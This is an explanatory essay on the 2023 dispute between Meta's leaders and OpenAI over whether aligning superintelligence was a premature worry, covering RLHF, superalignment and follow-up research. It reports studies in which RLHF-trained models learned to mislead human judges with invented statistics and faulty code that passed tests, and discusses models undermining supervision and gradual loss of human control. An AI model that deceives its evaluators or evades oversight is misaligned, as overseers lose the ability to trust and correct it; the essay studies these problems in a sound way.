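# Meta's 2023 position that worries about aligning superintelligence were premature

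## The 2023 dispute and who spoke for Meta

During 2023 several leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, argued publicly that it was too early to worry about controlling machines far more capable than people. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, said that nobody yet had a design for such a machine. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's dealings with governments, said that its AI models fell far short of anything described in warnings about AI. Meta's main competitors disagreed. In May the heads of the leading AI laboratories OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that existing methods for controlling AI would not work on machines much cleverer than people. Thirteen days later Meta released Llama 2, a language model whose safety training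 relied on the same kind of method.

### The terms

ChatGPT and Llama are both based on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Clegg described the process as joining the dots in huge collections of text and guessing which word comes next, MyJoyOnline reported. What the network learns is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the predictions. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, according to *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper Meta published with the model.

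A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes its numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and change it. OpenAI did not release the weights of its best model, GPT-4, and customers could use it only through services the company controlled. Meta called its practice "open source", a slightly loose use of the term, since users of Llama 2 had to accept a policy that prohibited some applications.

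Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A network trained only to predict text does not do this reliably. It may follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. By 2023 the standard remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that score well on a learned model of human preferences.

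RLHF starts with people comparing answers. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot whether it is all right to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and the chatbot produces two answers. One says that any dose is fine, and the other warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and recommends asking a pharmacist. The tester marks the warning as better. Engineers then train another network, the reward model, on many thousands of such choices. It learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people preferred, so it can grade answers that no person has read. The engineers have the chatbot produce new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Touvron and colleagues used this method for Llama 2; their testers wrote the questions and also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. The method depends on people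 being able to tell which of two answers is better, and OpenAI's objection in July was about that dependence.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. In OpenAI's July announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike said they chose this word over "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually a machine about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks) to stress a much higher level of capability. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Sutskever and Leike wrote about both extinction and disempowerment, while the May statement covered only extinction.

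The word "alignment" also caused some confusion, because people used it for very different systems. Touvron and colleagues meant getting a chatbot to follow instructions and suit its raters' preferences, while OpenAI meant getting systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. So there was no contradiction when Meta's engineers reported progress on alignment in the same month that OpenAI announced it had no solution.

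### From GPT-4 to Llama 2

OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest LLM of its time, in March 2023. Meta was behind, and its engineers openly reported this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Touvron and colleagues listed 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 (a figure from OpenAI) and 68.9 per cent for the largest Llama 2 model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 67.0 per cent and the Llama 2 model scored 29.9 per cent.

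An open letter that spring called for a pause in AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised it for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed (Fortune, 2023), and many other leading figures did not sign it either. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence whose signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It does not mention a pause or any other particular measure. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft.

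The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, and points out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Fortune reported more broadly that "no one from Meta" had. The names at the top of the published list are consistent with Fortune's claim, although the organisers mentioned only leaders. LeCun's absence drew particular notice because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who headed the list. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* and The Decoder's *Existential risk* both mentioned his absence.

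However, a missing signature is weak evidence of what a person believed. The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of LLMs, was also missing from the list, though he had just testified in the US Senate in favour of more AI regulation. The many statements Meta's leaders made are better evidence of their views.

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that it never honoured the pledge. Sutskever and Leike acknowledged that superintelligence seemed far off but believed it could arrive within the decade. They wrote that reinforcement learning from human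 feedback (RLHF) would not scale to superintelligence because people would be unable to supervise it reliably.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. Researchers had already sent it more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama, released in February. Meta (2023) made the new model's weights free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The company also argued that openness was safer because a large community of outside developers would find and fix faults quickly.

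The next morning Clegg defended the release on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. He said many of the existential warnings concerned models that did not yet exist, and that the models Meta was publishing were "far, far, far short of that" and in many ways "quite stupid", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*. Wendy Hall, co-chair of the British government's AI Review, had compared the release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called that "complete hyperbole".

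Clegg's remark was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. He called the models Meta was releasing stupid, but the MyJoyOnline report opens by applying that description to current AI models in general. The difference mattered because GPT-4 was already in use, and Llama 2 was some way behind the industry's best models.

### Who held which post

Before the dispute, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had reorganised the company's AI work. On 27 February he announced a product group for generative AI, which produces text and images. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice-president who had spent 16 years at Apple, led the group and reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. Fortune (2023) reported that the group drew dozens of employees from teams across the company.

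This group, called GenAI, wrote the Llama 2 paper. Its 68 authors give their affiliation as "GenAI, Meta" and thank Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri as the group's executives. LeCun is not listed as an author or named in the acknowledgements. He joined the company in 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research), and directed it until 2018. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. He had great scientific authority when he spoke about superintelligence, but he was not reporting on work he had done on Llama 2.

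Joelle Pineau headed AI research at Meta, but her recorded part in Llama 2 was small. Touvron and colleagues thank her as one of the early reviewers who helped them improve the paper. Still, research and product were less separate than an organisation chart would suggest. Six of the fourteen people who wrote the first Llama paper also worked on the second as authors, and the second paper's acknowledgements credit four more of them with helping to start the new work.

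Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had led Britain's Liberal Democrats and served as deputy prime minister. He put the company's case to governments and the press. On technical matters, he relayed what others at the company had told him.

### Three claims under one name

In 2023, different people made at least three separate claims about AI risk that writers often treat as one position, "Meta's stance."

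LeCun said that nobody could yet work out how to align superintelligence because nobody had a design for it. He did not say that RLHF had solved alignment. He did not expect LLMs to lead to superintelligence, and he proposed building a different kind of system.

The executives claimed that the models of the day were far too weak to threaten anyone. A person can believe this and also believe that superintelligence will arrive in ten years, in a hundred, or never.

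Touvron and colleagues made a safety claim about one family of models, Llama 2. They trained its chat versions to handle harmful requests safely, then tested them and rival chatbots on roughly 2,000 hostile prompts. The Llama 2 models broke the safety guidelines about as rarely as the others or more rarely. The researchers cautioned that their testing was in English and could not cover every situation, that the human raters' judgements were subjective, and that the content standards were likely to favour their own model.

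The claims were understandably mixed up, because Clegg made two of them in a single interview. After calling Meta's models stupid, he said, according to The Irish Times, that 350 people had spent months stress-testing them and that Llama 2 was safer than any other LLM available on the internet. The paper gives the same number of testers but makes no claim as strong as his safety ranking.

The claims also require different evidence to test. Anyone who downloaded the weights could start checking the paper's claim the same day. The executives' statements applied only to the models of 2023, so the question had to be asked again for each stronger model. LeCun's claim is the hardest to settle because it depends on what kind of system eventually reaches superintelligence, if any does, and on whether useful work on aligning it can begin before anyone knows what it will look like.

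## What Meta's leaders argued: no design yet, and safety as engineering

On 22 June 2023, LeCun took part in the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development posed an existential threat. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it did not, against Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had led the call for a pause with Elon Musk. Griffiths (2023) interviewed the speakers beforehand and asked LeCun for the one point he wanted the audience to remember. LeCun answered that AI safety was "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets, the earliest type of jet engine, safe. He said that nobody had yet invented a system that could match a person, so asking how to make one safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930.

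LeCun did not lay his argument out in steps, but his statements from that year fit together roughly like this:

1. Engineers can make a machine safe only once they have a credible design for it.
2. In 2023 nobody had a credible design for AI as capable as a person, let alone more capable.
3. Engineers make complicated machines reliable by building, testing and correcting them over many years. They never "solve" safety once.
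4. AI will approach human ability gradually, and developers will test each version before they give it any power. They can therefore correct its faults while the faults are still small.

If all four are true, it was too early in 2023 to fear losing control of superintelligence, and too early to promise a solution.

### The case for waiting

The claim about design matters because safety work depends on the details of the system. An engineer who wants to stop a turbine blade from snapping needs to know what metal it is made from, how hot the surrounding gas gets and how fast the blade spins. Without those facts, the engineer can't calculate whether it will hold. With AI, the engineer would want to know how the system represents its goals, whether it plans ahead, and what it keeps learning after release. Researchers who guess wrong could spend years on safeguards for a kind of machine that nobody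 builds.

In a 2023 TIME interview, Yann LeCun called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", because no good design for a superintelligent system existed yet. He added that almost anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. On this view, a long list of AI disaster scenarios shows very little, because people could have drawn up a similar list for the jet engine.

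LeCun responded on Twitter that month to OpenAI's announcement of 5 July, writing that nobody could simply solve the alignment problem, and certainly not in four years. He added that nobody had solved safety for turbojets, cars or rockets in that sense either, because engineers make such machines reliable by continually refining them.

That is a good answer to anyone who expects a single technique to settle the matter permanently. But Sutskever and Leike had promised only to solve the core problems, and a field can do that with decades of refining still ahead. Jet engineers, for example, had to find alloys that stayed strong in burning gas before they had an engine worth refining.

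Much of the argument depends on LeCun's expectation that progress will be gradual. He told Griffiths that the first systems of the right kind would be considerably less intelligent than people. Developers would run them in a sandbox, a computer environment where a program cannot affect anything outside, and could switch them off. They would then make the systems smarter little by little. At a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June, he said that people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*).

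On Twitter that spring, he described this as the way any new technology normally develops. Engineers build a prototype, try it on a small scale, release it to a limited group, fix the problems, and only then release it widely. Fast Company Middle East reported that after the release of Llama 2, he used the example of a car that goes three miles an hour and crashes often. At that speed, engineers can learn from crashes that hurt hardly anyone.

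He opposed the six-month pause on the same reasoning, that safety comes from building and correcting systems. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he said he favoured regulating products but saw no point in regulating research, because slowing research would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make the technology safer.

He also told Griffiths that if developers found they could not make such a system safe, they would not build it. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned because of the danger.

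### What he said about the models of 2023

Meta's leaders did not claim in these arguments that engineers already knew how to align LLMs. LeCun told Griffiths that systems such as ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and that just making them larger would not change this. In Paris he agreed with people who called LLMs unsafe, and disagreed with them only about whether LLMs were the future. Kahn also reports that LeCun thought there might be no way to give these models guardrails that users could not easily overcome.

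Five weeks after that event, Meta released Llama 2 with the kind of guardrails LeCun had just disparaged. The Llama 2 paper is therefore poor evidence of what he believed. His confidence about the distant future also doesn't show that the paper's methods worked.

LeCun's own proposal was objective-driven AI, in which a system plans each action by searching for one that meets its built-in objectives without breaking any of its built-in guardrails. Fine-tuning makes bad answers less likely but leaves them possible, whereas LeCun told TIME that an objective-driven system could not, "by construction", produce an output that violated its guardrails. LeCun (2024) described such systems as safe "By design, not by fine-tuning" in slides for a talk at Harvard that March.

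The guarantee depends on how good the guardrails and the system's predictions are. If a guardrail forbids injuring people but the system wrongly predicts that a certain chemical is harmless, the guardrail will not stop it from releasing the chemical. LeCun acknowledged that somebody would have to design the guardrails, but he thought this would be easier than critics supposed because it resembled writing laws for people.

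### Clegg's models that do not exist

Clegg's argument was simpler and did not depend on any theory of engineering. In his BBC interview of 19 July, he said the fear was of AI that develops autonomy, thinks for itself and reproduces itself. *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ‘quite stupid’* (Taylor, 2023) quotes his contrast with the models Meta was releasing, which he called "vast textual databases" with "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". The database comparison is loose, since a model holds weights and not documents, but his main point was reasonable because Llama 2 could not do what the warnings described.

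Taylor also quotes a narrower version of his boast about safety than The Irish Times does. In her account, he compared Llama 2 only with other open-source LLMs, which excludes GPT-4.

Sutskever and Leike would have agreed that superintelligence did not exist, but they disagreed with Clegg about what follows from that. Even correct warnings about a future machine are made before it exists. Showing that a warning is premature requires comparing the time left before the machine arrives with the time needed to prepare. OpenAI's researchers had estimated both. In his quoted remarks, Clegg reassured people about Llama 2 but gave neither estimate, which left open whether it was too early to prepare.

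### Pineau's infinite cost

Pineau objected to the way people reasoned about the risk. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, a newsletter for MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä (2023) observed that by June 2023 public discussion had moved in six months from chatbots writing funny sea shanties to AI causing human extinction. In the newsletter, which OODA Loop excerpted, she contrasted the warnings of extreme risks from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with Meta, which was "going the other way". LeCun told the magazine that fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous", according to AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

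Pineau made a more careful argument, which she also gave to MIT Technology Review that month. People normally weigh a risk by multiplying the probability of an outcome by how bad it would be. Those most worried about extinction, she said, had in effect treated it as infinitely bad. She argued that this makes rational discussion of other outcomes impossible and leaves no attention for harms that AI is already causing.

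The arithmetic supports her. If extinction has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If *H* is infinite, the expected harm is infinite whether *p* is one in two or one in a billion, and any finite harm, however certain, counts for nothing beside it. This method ought to trouble the worried side more than it troubles Meta, because cutting the probability of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent leaves the expected harm infinite, so even the best safety research achieves nothing measurable.

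It is unclear how many people reasoned like that. The May statement compared extinction from AI with other risks, which would make no sense if extinction were infinitely bad. In the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio breaks the path to catastrophe into four statements and invites experts to give each a probability. The first is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a price a midsize company could afford. A reader who thought each statement had an even chance, given the ones before it, would give the whole chain a probability of about 6 per cent, which others could dispute and compare with other estimates.

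Pineau's objection still has some force against people who count every future generation among the losses, because their figure for *C* is finite but so large that even a minute probability outweighs everything else. It has very little force against someone who thinks the chance is several per cent and counts only people now alive.

Her point about attention is a separate, factual claim, and people with no connection to Meta made it too. An essay in Noema warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. This could well have happened in some newsrooms and ministries. But on 14 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament passed its draft of the AI Act. Kahn reported that the draft put stricter requirements on high-risk uses of AI and banned some outright, including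 real-time biometric surveillance. One vote on a long-prepared law doesn't settle the question, but it shows that legislators could still act on present harms when talk of extinction was at its height.

### What aviation paid for its safety record

TIME's editors inserted a note into LeCun's answer about turbojets, pointing out that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had resulted in thousands of passenger deaths.

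The Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, shows how this happened. Its makers tested it before it entered service in 1952, but early in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing everyone on board. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure to simulate repeated flights. The metal cracked from fatigue much sooner than the makers' tests had suggested it would. What the investigators learned made later airliners safer.

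The editors' note bears on the third step of LeCun's argument, that reliability comes from refinement, but does not refute it. Refinement did make flying safe, though LeCun acknowledged that it took decades. He also told TIME that it would have been stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. But the Comet's makers did test, and passengers still died from a fault that the tests had missed. The process worked because each crash left the investigators, the manufacturers and nearly all other travellers alive to benefit from the lesson. The turbojet analogy therefore holds for AI only if failures stay small enough for people to recover from them, which LeCun's fourth step has to guarantee.

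### One try or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had warned about superintelligence for about two decades, denied that it could. LaForge (2023), in *Runaway AI not likely*, summarises his warning that people must get alignment right from the start because they will not get a second chance. If a machine can defeat every attempt to correct it, its makers cannot fix their mistakes.

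LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter in April 2023, often heatedly. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering, and Yudkowsky brought up Facebook's effect on depressed teenagers. LeCun compared advanced AI to corporations, which are in some ways more capable than any individual but which people still restrain by law. Yudkowsky answered that a crowd does not add up to a superior mind. He conceded that all of Meta's staff with spears could overrun one defender with a spear, but he was not sure that together they exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance.

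LeCun's comparison with corporations gives his argument less support than it needs. Legislators usually write and amend company law after companies have done damage, so company law is another example of learning from failures that people survived.

He gave a better reply in other posts that spring, where he called it utterly impossible for an AI system to improve itself so fast that nobody could intervene (a "hard takeoff"). At worst, he wrote, developers would not find a good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. In June he similarly told Griffiths that nobody would turn on a machine one day and find that it had suddenly surpassed human intelligence.

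LaForge also thought that Yudkowsky's warning rested on a hard takeoff, and offered a mathematical reason to doubt one. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. An AI system therefore could not always prove that a rewritten version of itself was an improvement. This is true, but it does not show that rapid self-improvement is impossible. Programmers face the same limit and improve software every day, because they can test particular programs without a method that works for all of them, and a machine could do the same. LeCun may still be right that rapid self-improvement is unlikely.

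Slow progress would not remove the danger altogether. Suppose that developers improve a system in small steps over twenty years, testing it in a sandbox at each step, and then let it run something important. Even if its abilities grew gradually, its opportunity to do harm would increase suddenly at that point. Its good behaviour in the sandbox is encouraging, but it has not yet shown that it can be trusted outside, just as a cashier who has never held the keys to the vault has not yet shown that he can be trusted with them.

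Tegmark, in his own interview with Griffiths, questioned whether developers would be as careful as LeCun assumed. He said people had advised for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to code or manipulate people, and companies had already done all three under commercial pressure. He also described how people could lose control gradually, through steps that were each well tested and profitable. Companies and armies that kept human managers and generals would lose to those run by AI, until people no longer controlled very much.

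This weakens LeCun's argument. He had a good case against the scenario in which a machine becomes all-powerful overnight, but for slower scenarios he also had to assume that tests would reveal a dangerous fault in time and that companies would stop when they did. His example of nuclear-powered cars shows that engineers sometimes abandon a dangerous technology. But a superintelligent system would give a company or an army a far greater advantage than a nuclear-powered car would have given its owner, so the temptation to continue would be much stronger.

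### Whether safety work has to wait for a design

The remaining objection is to the first step of the argument, that nobody can make a machine safe before having a design for it. Critics replied that preparation has to start earlier, because the safety work might take longer than the time between the first credible design and the first dangerous machine. Waiting would do little harm if that interval were thirty years, but it would be disastrous if the interval were two years and the research took ten. LeCun's claim that the worry was premature thus depends on his forecast of slow progress, though he usually presented the lack of a design as reason enough.

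In 2023, nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that such uncertainty calls for precaution. Not knowing the date is a reason to start the work that might take longest, though that work may still fail. LeCun could fairly answer that much early research would turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine.

His choice of 1930 slightly weakens his argument, because Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet that January, though he did not have an engine running until 1937. An engineer who read the application could not have certified a jet for passengers, but could have begun to worry about the heat of the turbine blades. Rough designs exist long before a finished machine does, and some safety questions already make sense at that stage.

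LeCun told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make these systems safe, and he proposed hard-wired objectives and guardrails for a machine that nobody had built. He told Griffiths that "we don't know if it works," but a few sentences later he said that he had a solution and was not worried. If an untested sketch could justify his confidence, other researchers could reasonably use untested sketches to look for problems. His own practice does not fit the strict version of his first step, that safety work must wait for a credible design, though it does fit a weaker version in which detailed engineering has to wait and early ideas may prove irrelevant.

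The second step, that no credible design existed in 2023, depended on his doubts about LLMs. He thought they lacked essential components, and most of his comparison with turbojets in 1930 assumes that he was right. But he also told Griffiths that if he was wrong, and developers could reach human-level intelligence by enlarging existing models, the resulting systems would be intrinsically unsafe. For anyone who thought enlarging them was likely to work, the design was already in use and the worry was not premature.

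## OpenAI's opposing claim: whether people can supervise systems abler than themselves

OpenAI's argument of July 2023 was about a training method that engineers were already using, so it did not depend on the design for superintelligence that LeCun said was missing. OpenAI made the argument in two sentences, which come to this:

1. RLHF depends on people being able to judge what an AI system does.
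2. People will not be able to judge reliably what systems much smarter than themselves do.
3. RLHF will therefore not scale to superintelligence.

LeCun did not dispute the conclusion of this argument. He already considered chatbots intrinsically unsafe, but he objected to the promise of a solution within four years.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from those two premises alone. In RLHF, testers compare only a sample of a model's answers. The finished chatbot then handles millions of questions that no tester has seen, mostly in the way the testers would have wanted. So OpenAI also had to assume that good behaviour stops carrying over once the unchecked work becomes much harder than the checked work. Sutskever and Leike came close to saying this in a footnote about other assumptions that might fail, including that models would go on generalising favourably after release and that they would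 remain unable to detect and undermine supervision during training.

A critic can therefore reply that people may be able to judge work far better than they can produce it, that AI systems may be able to help them judge, or that good behaviour may carry over further than OpenAI feared.

OpenAI's plan relied on the last two possibilities. The team meant to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step. AI systems would help evaluate tasks that people found hard to evaluate alone, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also study how far good behaviour extends to tasks that nobody can supervise. It would automatically search trained models for bad behaviour and problems in their internal workings, and it would deliberately train some misaligned models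 to see whether its checks caught them.

The plan is appealing because nobody has to supervise a superintelligence directly. People check a machine about as able as themselves, that machine helps to check a slightly abler one, and so on. But errors can build up. If each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving what people wanted, the chance of preserving it through ten handovers would be only about 60 per cent.

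### Judging what one could not write

The Llama 2 paper has a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision", but in it Touvron and colleagues were explaining why RLHF had worked better than many of them had expected, not answering OpenAI.

At the start of the project, many of the team preferred supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by annotators. But the annotators' writing varied in quality, and the model learned from their poor answers too. Even at its best, the model's performance was "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". Comparing answers removes that cap, because the model sometimes writes something no annotator would have thought of, and annotators can still see that it is the better of two answers. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that people who are not accomplished artists can still appreciate and criticise art.

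This is a good point, and it applies even more strongly in some fields than in art. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may be beyond any person, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them together to check the answer. OpenAI's second premise is therefore false for some tasks, but the argument still matters if the premise is true for some important ones.

The two teams agreed more than their headings suggest, since both assumed that human judgement limits what RLHF can teach. Touvron and colleagues had found that this limit is higher than the one set by human writing, and OpenAI was asking what happens when models exceed it.

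Art is also an unusually favourable example, because people's appreciation is a large part of what makes art good. If nearly every reader prefers one poem to another, it is hard to say they are all mistaken. But a program that controls a dam's gates has to work correctly whatever people think of it, and someone who picks the neater of two programs may pick the one that causes a flood. The same problem can arise with ordinary chatbot answers. In the earlier example of ibuprofen and blood thinners, a tester who knew nothing about either drug might well have preferred the friendlier answer.

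So Touvron and colleagues had good grounds for their claim as applied to writing that annotators can understand. They did not test it, or say they had tested it, on work that annotators cannot check.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave judges a harder task. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and give an argument for its answer, and another small model to write programs. They then trained both with RLHF and compared people's verdicts on outputs from before and after that training.

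Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on careful human judgements of the same kind of task and the other on the general preferences of people using a public chatbot-comparison site.

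| What the researchers trained | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

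Approval rose in every case, but the outputs were hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

The judges' comments suggest why. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant, and the judges noticed. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that looked authoritative. The programs became harder to read, but faulty ones could still pass all the tests the judges wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

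Wen and colleagues also trained models against the true answers instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the feedback caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study doesn't show that the models were too clever for people. Judges in the reading test had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. The researchers took the correct answers from other people, who had no time limit. The programming result also comes partly from the study's design. The reward there depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, so the model would naturally get good at easy tests. The researchers chose this reward after watching how their judges worked, though, and it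 matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another.

The experiment is better evidence of what happens when OpenAI's second premise is true. If judges miss certain errors, whether from lack of time or ability, RLHF can push a model towards those errors while the developers see approval going up.

OpenAI planned to look for trouble inside models. Other researchers had done this with a detector that read a model's internal activity and caught deliberately planted flaws in code almost perfectly. But when Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own models, it did little better than guessing.

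### Weak supervisors and strong students

By then, OpenAI's team had tested the argument's unstated assumption that good behaviour would not carry over beyond what the supervisor could judge. The team had no superhuman model to experiment on, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) it substituted a weak model for the human supervisor and a much stronger model for the superhuman one.

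They first trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained the strong model, the "student", on those flawed labels. Finally they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

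Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 90 per cent right when it learns from correct labels. If the strong model scores 75 per cent after learning from the supervisor's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap. It would score 60 per cent and recover none of the gap if it just copied the supervisor, mistakes included.

The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student during training for keeping its confident answers even where they contradicted the labels, which raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent. Their explanation is that the strong model could already do the tasks, and the weak labels only had to indicate which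 task people wanted.

Chess puzzles gave less encouraging results. Students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and for a given supervisor, the share recovered fell as the student got stronger. Results improved considerably when training went up through models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next. This method, a small version of the chain of handovers in OpenAI's plan, helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in the third test.

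In the third test, the one most relevant to RLHF, the students had to learn which of two chatbot answers people preferred, as a reward model does. They usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20. When students were much stronger than their supervisors, they often improved at first and then got worse with more training, because they began to learn their supervisors' mistakes.

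Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would "likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". This claim is more careful and better supported than the one OpenAI made in July.

Burns and colleagues named two differences that would make supervising superhuman models harder than their experiment. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about how humans think, so imitating a human supervisor's errors may be easier for them than imitating GPT-2's errors was for GPT-4. GPT-4 had also been trained on text by people who could do the experiment's tasks well, whereas future models will have no human-written examples of superhuman work to learn from. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how developers would build superhuman models, which was much the same point LeCun had made, but they thought it reasonable to start experimenting anyway.

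A later mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), found that, under certain assumptions, a strong model must outperform its weak teacher by at least the amount on which the two disagree. But it also found that the main limits come from the teacher's quality. The teacher has to handle new examples well and be confident only where it is usually right, and training the strong model too much on the teacher's labels does harm.

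Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after announcing the four-year effort. OpenAI then disbanded the team, before it had taken the work much further, and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that safety had been losing out to new products, and he went to Anthropic. The team's end is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities but not of whether the supervision argument is correct. The research continued at Anthropic with Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both co-written the weak-to-strong paper.

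### Meta's researchers and superhuman feedback

Some researchers at Meta, meanwhile, started from a premise much like OpenAI's. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote that superhuman agents would need superhuman feedback, and that reward models trained on human preferences might be "bottlenecked by human performance level". The seven researchers were from Meta and New York University, and none had co-written the Llama 2 paper.

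Their solution was to have the model grade its own answers. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and graded them, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. They then repeated the process, with the improved model both writing and grading the answers.

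GPT-4 judged the results. The second version of the model beat the first in 55.5 per cent of comparisons and lost in 11.7 per cent, with the rest tied. The third version beat the second in 47.7 per cent and lost in 12.5 per cent. It also placed above one of the 2023 releases of GPT-4 on a public ranking.

That is an impressive gain from so little human data, but Yuan and colleagues did not show that the model judged better than people. They scored its judgement by how closely its rankings matched people's, so a better judge would have scored lower for disagreeing with them. Answers to mathematical and logical questions did not improve. The researchers thought the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew, and they expected the gains to level off in practice.

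The Meta researchers wanted feedback good enough to make models more capable, while OpenAI wanted feedback that would keep capable models under control. A model that grades itself could be useful for the first purpose but dangerous for the second, because any fault in its judgement would feed back into its training. Still, it is hard to describe Meta as seeing no problem, since within six months of the Llama 2 release some of its own researchers had written that human preferences might not be good enough feedback.

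### Help with the judging

If people cannot judge an AI system's answers alone, other AI systems might help them. In a debate, for example, two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This makes the judge's job easier than working out the answer alone.
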